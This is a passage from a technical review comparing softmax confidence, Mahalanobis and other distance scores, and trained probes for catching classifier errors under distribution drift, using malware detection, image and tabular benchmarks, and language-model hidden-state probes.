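Herzog and colleagues state that F1 on the kept apps doesn't estimate detection after analysts have reviewed the rejected ones. A correct detection counts as lost if the app is referred to an analyst, even though the analyst may confirm it the same day. The measure is also easy to inflate. Barbero and colleagues note that a detector can reach a high F1 by keeping only a few safe predictions.

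Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, score the model and its reviewers together. If reviewers are always right, then

combined accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed items that the model got wrong

In the example month, the model classifies 94 percent of the 1,000 apps correctly. Under the first score, 20 apps (2 percent) go to analysts. The model misclassified 8 of these (40 percent), and correcting them raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

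*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proposes measures including classification quality, the share of cases in which the system either keeps a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. Classification quality therefore falls when the system rejects correct predictions as well as when it keeps wrong ones. The next table applies these measures to the worked month, assuming that the first score's 8 errors were 4 missed malware apps and 4 false alarms.

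| Measure | No referrals | First score: 12 detections, 8 errors | Second score: 3 missed malware, 17 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on kept apps | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy after review | 94.0% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| F1 after review | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Classification quality | 94.0% | 93.6% | 92.6% |

The first score does worse only on the kept apps. If analysts label every app they review correctly, it leaves fewer mistakes in the final labels because more of the misclassified apps went to review. By the same reasoning, reviewing the 400 most uncertain Hypercube apps each month would correct more errors with softmax than with either native score.

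Kivlichan and colleagues found that sending a model's most uncertain predictions to human moderators works well for online comments, even when the data change. They trained models to recognize toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and then used the models on comments from news sites. Sending moderators the comments with a predicted probability of toxicity closest to 0.5 consistently beat sending those with the highest probability. However, the study used simulated moderators who never made mistakes.

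The right measure for a malware detector depends on whether users can install an app while it waits for review. If an app store blocks the app until an analyst clears it, referring a detection takes some of the analyst's time but doesn't expose users to the malware. If users can install the app in the meantime, the referral leaves known malware available, and F1 on the kept apps captures part of that harm. F1 still weights false alarms and missed malicious apps equally. An anonymous reviewer of the study asked for a measure with explicit costs, but Herzog and colleagues didn't add one.

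Perfect review also requires enough analysts. CADE's softmax referred an average of 993 apps a month, so a team that could review only 400 would leave the rest without a verified label.

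## Benchmarks on images and tables: which score wins where

In the malware tests, softmax confidence often ranked errors better than distance scores did, but it did worse on some datasets. Benchmarks on images and tables can help explain why, because researchers choose the kind of drift and the type of network.

### Comparing scores on the same task

Until 2022, researchers working on misclassification and on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection mostly tested uncertainty scores separately. Misclassification researchers used test data that resembled the training data, while OOD researchers used unfamiliar classes and didn't check which familiar inputs the classifier got wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that both groups want to catch a classifier's failures, so they should compare all their scores on that task.

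FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, includes images of animals from camera traps, tissue samples from several hospitals, everyday objects and house numbers. Among other scores, it compares softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance, the largest logit, and three methods that train a network to estimate its own reliability. The measure is AURC, for which lower is better. For tests with new classes, they left out the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so these tests measure only how well a score separates new classes from correct predictions.

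The table shows how often softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance each had the better AURC with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. The examples are for a classifier that separates apes from bears.

| Test data | Example | Softmax better | Mahalanobis better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | A new photograph of a known kind of ape | 6 | 0 |
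| Sub-class shift | A kind of ape absent from training | 4 | 0 |
| Corruption | A blurred or noisy photograph | 2 | 0 |
| New class, similar context | A meerkat | 1 | 3 |
| New class, different context | A house number | 2 | 5 |

Softmax confidence won all twelve tests on known classes, often by a wide margin. On camera-trap images with sub-class shift, its AURC was 0.071, compared with 0.170 for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance won eight of the eleven tests with new classes, but by smaller relative margins. For example, when a CIFAR-10 network received CIFAR-100 photographs, Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 0.185, compared with 0.192 for softmax confidence.

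Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beats softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures, and that OOD methods have an advantage only when new classes come from a very different context. But in their results, Mahalanobis distance also beat softmax in three of the four tests with new classes from a similar context. Softmax, however, did slightly better when CIFAR networks received house numbers, which should have been an easy case for a distance score.

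The methods that learn to estimate reliability did poorly outside the datasets their inventors had used. On ordinary camera-trap images, their AURCs with a convolutional network were 0.096 to 0.143, worse than the 0.062 for softmax confidence.

Rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. On CIFAR-10, 82 percent of the ViT's confidences rounded to exactly 1 in 32-bit precision, the usual setting. The failure AUROC was 0.859 in 32-bit precision and 0.949 in 64-bit precision, which Jaeger and colleagues used for the benchmark. Comparisons that don't correct for this rounding favor distance scores, especially on accurate networks with high confidence.

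### When familiar errors and unfamiliar inputs both count

A deployed classifier may encounter new classes as well as misclassify known ones. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2022 paper by Xia and Bouganis, therefore treats both as failures. Its loss for an accepted prediction is 0 if the prediction is correct, β if the input is in-distribution but misclassified, and 1 − β if the input is out-of-distribution.

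Which score is better can depend on whether a benchmark counts rejecting a misclassified familiar image as a mistake. Suppose a test set contains 80 correctly classified familiar images, 20 misclassified familiar images and 100 unfamiliar images. Score A rejects 60 unfamiliar images, 15 misclassified familiar images and 5 correctly classified ones. Score B rejects the same number of unfamiliar and correctly classified images, but only 5 misclassified ones. Score B looks like the better OOD detector because it rejects 10 percent of familiar images, while score A rejects 20 percent. But score B accepts 55 images that are unfamiliar or misclassified, compared with 45 for score A.

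Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with nature photographs from iNaturalist as the OOD data. They compared softmax confidence with the energy score, which is computed from all the logits:

energy score = log Σ_c exp(z_c)

The energy score was better than softmax at OOD detection, but only because it gave misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correct predictions. It was no better than softmax at separating unfamiliar images from correct predictions, and it was worse at separating misclassified familiar images from correct predictions. Softmax therefore did better when the task was to detect both unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones.

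Xia and Bouganis expect this of most scores that don't use the softmax output. Training fits the softmax probabilities to the chance of each label given the input, which is what is needed to judge a prediction on familiar data.

Their own score, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), keeps softmax confidence and adds a measure of unfamiliarity. With S₁ as softmax confidence and S₂ as the other measure, it is

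C = −(1 − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b (S₂ − a)))

One choice for S₂ is the sum of the absolute values of the embedding's entries, which tends to be small for unfamiliar images. This sum relies on the short embeddings that Pearce and colleagues observed in their boundary analysis. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on familiar data, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation.

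The last factor is 1.05 for an embedding of average size and stays between 1.02 and 1.14 within one standard deviation of the average. SIRC therefore ranks most of the familiar images almost exactly as softmax confidence does. The factor rises to 8.4 for an embedding five standard deviations below the average. An image with an embedding that small and a confidence of 0.95 gets a score of −0.42, the same as an image with an average-sized embedding and a confidence of 0.60.

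Because the formula multiplies the softmax uncertainty, it can't flag an image whose confidence is exactly 1. It also ranks an image with a confidence of 0.9999 as more certain than one with a confidence of 0.99 and an average embedding size, even if the first image's embedding size is five standard deviations below average.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on three convolutional architectures and nine OOD datasets, including medical images and random noise. SIRC consistently matched or beat softmax confidence, but the existing OOD methods did not. The ranking of those methods also depended on β, which an engineer can choose, and on the share of unfamiliar inputs, which the engineer usually doesn't know in advance.

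### The winning scores differ between networks

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a benchmark from November 2025 that was later revised, examines how the choice of network affects the ranking. It compares 22 scores on two main networks, a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a pre-trained ViT fine-tuned on each dataset. The training datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet.

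The researchers trained VGG-13 in three ways. The first used the ordinary cross-entropy loss and added an output that estimates confidence. The second mixed the network's prediction with the true label, and the third let the network assign some probability to abstaining when an image was uncertain.

They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Like Jaeger and colleagues, they compared OOD images only with correctly classified familiar images, and tested misclassified familiar images separately. For each setting, they identified every score that a rank test couldn't distinguish from the best one.

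| Test | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle OOD | Angle to class weights, boundary distance, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | Angle to class weights, boundary distance, nearest-neighbor guidance | Residual scores and pNML |

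The angle score, CTM, is the largest cosine between an embedding and any class's weight vector. Boundary distance is Liu and Qin's detector. Nearest-neighbor guidance adjusts a logit score by similarity to training embeddings. Reconstruction error measures how much of an embedding is lost by keeping only the directions in which training data vary most. Residual scores use the part of the embedding outside those directions. pNML combines the softmax probabilities with how unusual the embedding is.

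Softmax-based scores were again best at detecting errors on familiar images, with both networks. On OOD images, distance to the decision boundary did well on far shifts with VGG-13, after correction for the embedding's distance from the training mean. The rule of using boundary scores for near shifts and distance scores for far ones is therefore too simple.

Mahalanobis distance was seldom among the best scores. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 beforehand improved it in 93 percent of the comparisons with VGG-13 and 61 percent with the ViT, but it still rarely reached the top group. The scaled version did better in a separate test on ImageNet networks, where it was the best score in 34 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for the unscaled version.

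Removing directions with little variation also improved Mahalanobis distance on the convolutional networks in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not enough to put it in the top group. The improvement agrees with the finding by Li and colleagues that irrelevant directions can hide useful ones.

### Neural collapse as a predictor

The researchers looked for an explanation in neural collapse, a set of changes that often occur late in a classifier's training:

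- The embeddings of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means spread out evenly, in the arrangement that Pearce and colleagues call optimal.
- Each class's weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The classifier increasingly chooses the class with the nearest mean.

Real networks show these changes to different degrees. To measure how well weights and means align, let W be the matrix of all weight vectors and M the matrix of class means, each taken relative to the overall mean. Scaling both matrices to length 1 gives

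misalignment = ‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖² = 2 − 2 cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors. The value is 0 for perfect alignment and 2 if the matrices are at right angles. The average for each training dataset was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13, which corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.93. For the ViT it was between 0.85 and 1.27, a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.57.

This may explain why the angle score did well on VGG-13. If collapse is strong, a familiar embedding lies close to its class mean, which points in the same direction as the class's weight vector, so the cosine between the embedding and the weight vector is close to 1. An unfamiliar embedding between the class means has a lower cosine. If the weights and means are poorly aligned, even a typical familiar embedding can have a low cosine, which makes the score less useful.

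The two networks also differ in architecture and pre-training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of collapse. Comparisons within each type of network are more informative. For each pair of training configurations, the researchers measured how much the two differed in eight measures of collapse and how much their rankings of the 22 scores differed. The correlation between these differences was 0.70 for the ViT and 0.37 to 0.63 for the three ways of training VGG-13. It remained significant after they controlled for performance on familiar data.

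They then trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to predict, from the collapse measurements alone, which scores would be among the best. They applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network, where it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores. The table shows regret, which is how much worse the best shortlisted score did than the best of all 22. Regret is measured in AUGRC, a variant of AURC that counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs.

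| OOD group | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The selected shortlist reduced regret by 55 to 80 percent compared with the best fixed score, the angle score. But much of this reduction comes from having eight scores to choose from instead of one, since a random shortlist also beat the fixed score. Compared with random shortlists, the reduction was 36 percent for near and middle shifts and 65 percent for far ones. An engineer would also need labeled failures to find out which score on the shortlist was best.

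The prediction worked only between closely related convolutional networks. On the ViTs and on 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists did about as well. Collapse therefore helps explain the rankings, but it doesn't yet provide a general way to choose a score.

### Tightening the class clusters

If collapse affects which score works, an engineer might try to strengthen collapse during training. Center loss does part of this by penalizing the squared distance between each embedding and a learned center for its class. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested the effect of center loss on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

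Ray's detector combines embeddings from an early and a late layer, scales them to length 1 and computes their Mahalanobis distance. A small network turns this distance, the largest cosine similarity and the entropy of the class probabilities into one score. The out-of-distribution data were images of house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs from 50 classes unlike those in CIFAR-10, and random noise.

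With center loss, classification accuracy improved, but the average OOD AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small and comes from one architecture and one training dataset. The final score also uses cosine similarity and entropy, so the result doesn't show how much center loss changed the Mahalanobis distance itself.

Ray suggests that very tight clusters reduce the gaps between classes and distort the covariance matrix. Tightening could also hurt because center loss penalizes only training images and doesn't determine where unfamiliar images go. Suppose training embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and an unfamiliar image lies 5 units from the nearest class mean in that direction. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 25. If center loss halves the standard deviation and leaves the unfamiliar image where it is, the squared distance rises to 100. If it also pulls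 the image to 2 units from the mean, the squared distance falls to 16.

Ray also reports a large lead over other methods, with an AUROC of 0.948 compared with 0.897 for nearest-neighbor distance and 0.883 for an ensemble of five networks. This comparison is less fair because Ray trained the small network on 5,000 house-number images and on random noise, and both kinds of data also appeared in the test. The other methods had no such examples.

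Other results suggest the opposite. In 2025 experiments cited in *A Systematic Analysis*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan controlled the degree of neural collapse during training and found that more collapse improved OOD detection but made the networks' features less useful on new data. CADE's contrastive loss likewise helped find new malware families, but it also pushes different families apart, whereas center loss only pulls embeddings inward. The effect of tighter classes on detection may therefore depend on whether training preserves the space between them.

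### Harmful and harmless shifts in tables

Flagging an image from a new class is never a mistake, but medical or financial records in a table can change greatly without making the model less accurate. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can distinguish these harmless shifts from harmful ones.

The study covered TabPFN and TabICL, two prior-fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN learns from millions of synthetic tables before release. A user then gives it a labeled table and some new rows, and it predicts labels for those rows without further training.

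Seven of the 14 datasets were ordinary tables on subjects such as income, heart disease and bank customers. The other seven were images or texts that a pre-trained network had turned into embeddings, which the PFN treated as table columns. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if accuracy dropped by more than 4.8 percentage points, the smallest drop they could reliably distinguish from chance.

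Each monitor checked inputs in batches of 128, with its alarm threshold set to give false alarms on 5 percent of familiar batches. The table shows the average alarm rate over seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, so it responds less to inputs that are unusual for every class.

| Monitor | Alarms, harmful shifts | Alarms, harmless shifts |
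|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 86% | 86% |
| CALD, with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD, with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

Nearest-neighbor distance triggered alarms equally often for harmful and harmless shifts, and Mahalanobis distance triggered more for harmless ones. Softmax confidence distinguished the two kinds of shift much better, but it still gave a false alarm on more than half of the harmless batches. On one income dataset, all three scores triggered an alarm on every batch even though accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift.

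Softmax's advantage comes mainly from the image and text embeddings. On the five harmful shifts in those embeddings, softmax raised alarms on 99 percent of batches, compared with 50 percent for Mahalanobis distance and 80 percent for nearest-neighbor distance. Only two ordinary tables had harmful shifts. Both distances caught almost every batch from those tables, while softmax missed about a quarter of the heart-disease batches. But on the five ordinary tables with harmless shifts, the two distances gave false alarms on at least 95 percent of batches, compared with 66 percent for softmax.

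CALD, the detector Nguyen and colleagues propose, briefly retrains the PFN's last layers to disagree with their own predictions on the new batch while still fitting a set of familiar labeled examples. On a familiar batch, these two goals conflict, so the loss on the labeled examples stays high. CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

With TabICL, CALD matched softmax at detecting harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms, but with TabPFN it missed more harmful shifts than softmax did. Nguyen and colleagues used known OOD data to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset, which a real user couldn't do, though they report similar average results with a fixed rate.

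They also explain why no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. Let R be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, and suppose that the shift changes only how often each input occurs. Then

drop in accuracy = P_new(R) − P_old(R)

where P is the share of inputs in R before and after the shift. Suppose an income model makes all its mistakes on self-employed people, who remain 10 percent of the data. If the share of retirees rises from 20 to 50 percent, the data look very different but accuracy doesn't change. A distance score responds to the retirees anyway. Softmax confidence has an advantage if the mistakes lie near the decision boundary, but it can't locate R without labels either.

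A good batch monitor may still be poor at finding individual errors. Suppose a shift raises every uncertainty score by 0.3 standard deviations. For a single input, the score separates new data from old with an AUROC of only 0.58. The average over 128 inputs varies far less, so a test on that average with 5 percent false alarms would detect about 96 percent of the shifted batches, but it would not show which predictions were wrong.

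### Kind of shift, kind of failure and shape of the embedding

The image benchmark results are most consistent for errors on familiar classes, where softmax-based scores did best in all three benchmarks that tested them. Distance and other embedding scores become useful when inputs belong to new classes, and their ranking depends on the network. The table results show that a distance score can be sensitive to drift but still be a poor guide to whether the drift harms the classifier's performance. Tests with new classes can't reveal this weakness.

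The studies classify shifts as near or far differently. For a CIFAR-10 network, Jaeger and colleagues count house numbers as far, while *A Systematic Analysis* puts them in the middle group. Mahalanobis distance was the best ViT score in several of Jaeger and colleagues' tests with new classes, but it rarely led in the later benchmark, which included many newer competitors. The evidence on collapse also conflicts, and no one has yet tested center loss and controlled collapse on the same networks with the same scores.

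These conditions fit much of the malware evidence. CADE's distance did well at finding new malware families, which are new classes for a classifier that names families. For a detector that only labels apps malicious or harmless, the same families are a sub-class shift. Softmax did better on every image test of sub-class shift, and also on the newest malware dataset in AURORA. But it did worse than CADE's distance on two older datasets, so knowing the kind of shift isn't enough to predict which score will do better.

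## When a simple probe on learned embeddings does better

When a distance score does badly, either the embedding lacks the necessary information or the score fails to use it. Researchers can investigate which is true by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the fixed embedding. Three kinds of probe are relevant, and each needs different labels.

| Probe | What it predicts | Labels it needs | Whether they exist in deployment |
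|---|---|---|---|
| Class probe | The input's class | True classes | For old data, and for any recent inputs that people have labeled |
| Error probe | Whether the main classifier is wrong | True classes of inputs that the main classifier has already labeled | As above, but few of these inputs may be errors |
| OOD probe | Whether the input is out-of-distribution | Examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Not before the drift happens |

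After the drift, collection dates can label inputs as old or new for an OOD probe, but they don't show which new inputs the classifier gets wrong.

Labels for recent inputs are often scarce. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) write in *SEROA* that labels are usually unavailable once a classifier of encrypted network traffic is in use. For Android malware, Haque and colleagues cite estimates of more than 300,000 new samples a month, while analysts can review only about 80 a day. Antivirus vendors may take weeks to agree on a label for a new variant.

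### How a class probe relates to distance

A class probe and a Mahalanobis score can use exactly the same distances. Suppose that two equally common classes form Gaussian clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ. Write D_c² for the squared Mahalanobis distance from an embedding h to the mean of class c. The density of class c at h is then proportional to exp(−D_c²/2), and Bayes' rule gives class 1 the probability

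p₁ = exp(−D₁²/2) / (exp(−D₁²/2) + exp(−D₂²/2))

This is a softmax whose logits are −D₁²/2 and −D₂²/2. The gap between them, which a two-class probe can output as its only logit, is

m = (D₂² − D₁²) / 2

Both squared distances contain the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which cancels. What remains is linear in h:

m = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

The best class probe is therefore linear, with the weight vector Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), known as Fisher's linear discriminant. If one class is more common, only the constant changes. With nine harmless apps for every malicious one, it moves by ln 9, about 2.2, towards "harmless". If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms don't cancel and the best boundary is curved. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, learns the weights directly from labelled examples without assuming that each class is Gaussian.

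Suppose an embedding has squared distances of 1 to the mean of class 1 and 9 to the mean of class 2. The probe gives it a logit of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. If a shift in a direction unrelated to the classes adds 100 to both squared distances, the logit and confidence stay the same, but the distance to the nearest class mean grows from 1 to about 10, so only the distance score detects the shift. An embedding with squared distances of 1 to both means has a confidence of only 0.5, but its nearest distance is also 1, so only the probe detects the confusion between classes.

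Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how much this matters for a classifier's errors. They used ImageNet-trained image networks, whose last layer is a linear class probe trained together with the embedding. The test images were corrupted photographs, unusually difficult photographs, and drawings and other renditions, all from known classes. The table shows the average failure AUROC over 77 test conditions for three of the networks.

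| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. Like the logit in the derivation, it compares two distances instead of using only the smallest one. It came much closer to softmax confidence than plain nearest-neighbor distance did, which suggests that comparing classes matters more for finding these errors than distance itself.

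Shin and Kim also looked for information that softmax confidence lacks. Measuring distance from the predicted class instead of from all the training data raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they added softmax confidence, because the softmax output already contained most of the useful information in the class distances. Their score, CANARY, therefore discards the directions in which the training embeddings vary most, measures the distance to training examples of the predicted class in the remaining directions, and adds the result to softmax confidence. It did at least as well as softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons by E-AURC. The common shift that a class probe misses thus contains some information about errors, but the average gain in AUROC was less than 0.01 on all three networks in the table.

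### Probes trained to recognize unfamiliar inputs

An OOD probe can show whether an embedding contains information about a shift that a distance score does not use. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested this on networks that predict properties of materials from their atomic structure. It split the materials by composition or crystal shape, for example into carbides and everything else. The networks were trained on the larger group, and the smaller one was treated as OOD. Five properties, four network designs and 15 kinds of split gave 264 usable combinations.

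Two probes trained on labels that marked the OOD materials had slightly higher average AUROCs than 15 unsupervised detectors, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance. The detectors averaged between 0.496 and 0.531, while the linear probe averaged 0.543 and the other probe, a small neural network, averaged 0.542. Both probes had a median of about 0.5, so their lead came from a minority of combinations, some with AUROCs close to 1.

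| Property to predict | Linear probe | Average of 15 detectors | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 |
| Shear stiffness | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 |
| Resistance to compression | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 |

For refractive index and shear stiffness, the embeddings contained information about the shift that most detectors missed. Yu and colleagues call this a method bottleneck, because a better detector could help. For the other three properties, neither the probes nor the detectors beat chance, which they call an encoder bottleneck. For some of these properties, the two groups still differed substantially in chemical composition, so the networks had discarded the difference while learning to predict the property.

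Yu and colleagues call the probes "diagnostic ceilings, not deployable detectors" because they must be trained on labeled examples of the shift they are meant to detect. Li and colleagues used a linear classifier the same way in their study of image networks. The probes estimate how much information about the shift a linear model or small network can extract from the embedding, but a different kind of classifier might extract more.

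The gap is also small. The best single detector, cosine similarity to the nearest training material, trailed the linear probe by 0.031 on refractive index and 0.040 on shear stiffness. By that comparison, neither property would meet the 0.05 threshold that Yu and colleagues set for a method bottleneck.

Detecting OOD materials is also different from detecting bad predictions. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's average error was no larger on OOD materials than on familiar ones. Since these networks predict numbers instead of classes, the benchmark has no softmax confidence to compare with distance.

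### Whether an old probe still separates the classes

A class probe trained before the drift may fail even if the embedding still separates the classes. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give a formula for how well a linear probe with weights w separates two classes on shifted data. Let δ be the difference between the class means on those data, and Σ the average covariance within the classes. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio is

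SNR = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

This is the number of standard deviations between the average outputs for the two classes. If the outputs follow a bell curve within each class, then

AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC here measures how well the probe separates the classes, not how well its confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Fisher's discriminant, recalculated on the shifted data, has the highest possible SNR.

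If the best direction on the shifted data has an SNR of 4, the old probe's SNR is 4 times the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the best one. The angle is measured after rescaling the data to have equal spread in every direction.

| Angle between the old and best directions | SNR of the old probe | AUROC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 2 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
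| 120° | −2 | 0.08 |

The embedding separates the classes equally well in all four rows, so refitting the probe would restore an AUROC of 0.998 every time.

Ying and colleagues tested a related measure on language models, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general text classification. They compared each old probe with a probe trained on the shifted data, using a cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the shifted data vary more. A linear fit to this similarity explained at least 93 percent of the variation in AUROC in every setting. With ordinary cosine similarity, the figure was as low as 6 percent.

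The result explains why some probes transfer and others don't, but an engineer can't use it to predict whether a probe will transfer, because calculating the similarity requires labeled data from after the shift. With those labels, the engineer could measure the old probe's AUROC directly or train a new probe.

A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the decision boundary is still in the right place. Suppose the classes are four standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, with the boundary midway, and drift moves every embedding three standard deviations in that direction. The AUROC stays at 0.998, but the probe now mislabels 84 percent of one class. Changing the probe's constant would be enough to fix this, and should take fewer labels than learning a new direction.

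### Probes that predict errors

An error probe can learn patterns that neither softmax confidence nor a fixed distance formula captures. An early example is ConfidNet, a five-layer network from *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019). It takes a trained classifier's embedding and estimates the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. When the classifier is wrong, this probability can't exceed 0.5, however confident the wrong prediction is. If an image of a cat gets 0.90 for "dog" and 0.08 for "cat", softmax confidence is 0.90 but ConfidNet's training target is 0.08.

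ConfidNet had a higher failure AUROC than softmax confidence on every dataset tested, but never by more than 0.01. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.921, compared with 0.915 for softmax confidence and 0.885 for TrustScore. Part of the gain came from adjusting a copy of the network that computes the embedding, rather than from a probe on a fixed embedding.

A good classifier makes few errors on its training data, so there are few to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out 10 percent of the data instead. This helped slightly on CIFAR-100, where the classifier's accuracy was 96 percent on training images and 66 percent on held-out ones. On MNIST, where accuracy was above 97 percent on both, the small held-out set contained too few errors, and ConfidNet's performance dropped sharply. None of these experiments involved drift, and methods of this kind later did poorly on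 new datasets in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark.

Researchers now often train error probes on language models' hidden states, which are embeddings from inside the network. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 such probes and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. They compared the probes with sequence probability, which is the probability the model gives its whole answer and requires no training. Their measure is similar to a rescaled AURC, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

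| Score | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained on different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Probe on Mahalanobis-based features | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probe with fallback to sequence probability | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beat sequence probability only on data similar to its training data. For long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on unfamiliar data, though sequence probability was no better than chance there.

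Linear probes still did well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each dataset separately. So the hidden states contained information about errors, but its relationship to correctness had changed, much as an old class probe can point in the wrong direction.

The method in the last row uses Mahalanobis distance to combine the probe with sequence probability, giving sequence probability more weight as an answer gets farther from the training data. For short answers, this kept most of the probe's advantage on familiar data and avoided its losses on unfamiliar data. It didn't work for long answers, where sequence probability is uninformative.

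Some error probes keep working when the data drifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied mistakes in which a language model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. A probe trained once and then left unchanged beat the model's own confidence on all six models, by an average of 0.100, under changes to the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. With two of these changes combined, the probe still led on five of the six models. The task stayed the same in these tests, which may explain why the probe transferred better than probes did in Stacey and colleagues' tests on different tasks.

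A probe can perform worse when the type of disturbance changes, even if the task stays the same. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) fitted a logistic regression probe to predict failures of a robot-control model, using episodes in which something blocked the camera's view. The probe had an AUROC of 0.972 on those episodes, but 0.689 on episodes in which the camera shook instead.

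A probe's probabilities may be miscalibrated on a new type of question even when it still ranks answers usefully. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), this happened to a probe trained on factual questions and tested on mathematics problems. The probe also failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

### Refitting with recent labels

If the embedding still contains the relevant information, a few recent labels might be enough to repair a probe. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) notes that earlier studies got excellent results after shifts by retraining only a network's last layer, but they used large amounts of labeled data from the new distribution. Retraining that layer with few labels is harder.

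Simple probes do better when labels are scarce. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 labeled examples per subject area to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. Logistic regression was the best calibrated, while small neural networks overfitted. The training method also matters. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes trained step by step transferred about as well as more complex ones, while those fitted with a direct formula transferred less well.

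*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) presents a system for naming families of Windows malware and tests it on drifted data. Like CADE, FARM learns an embedding that groups samples by family, and it flags samples far from every known group. When enough flagged samples form a cluster, FARM uses a few labels to add a prototype, a reference point for the new family. It then assigns later samples to the nearest prototype. Choosing the nearer of two prototypes is equivalent to using a linear class probe with equal spread in every direction.

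FARM uses distance to find unfamiliar samples and recent labels to classify them. Its average F1 on new families was 0.85 with a few labels and 0.94 after full retraining. These scores show that the embedding was useful for families absent from its training, but not whether the refitted classifier's confidence would rank its remaining errors better than distance would.

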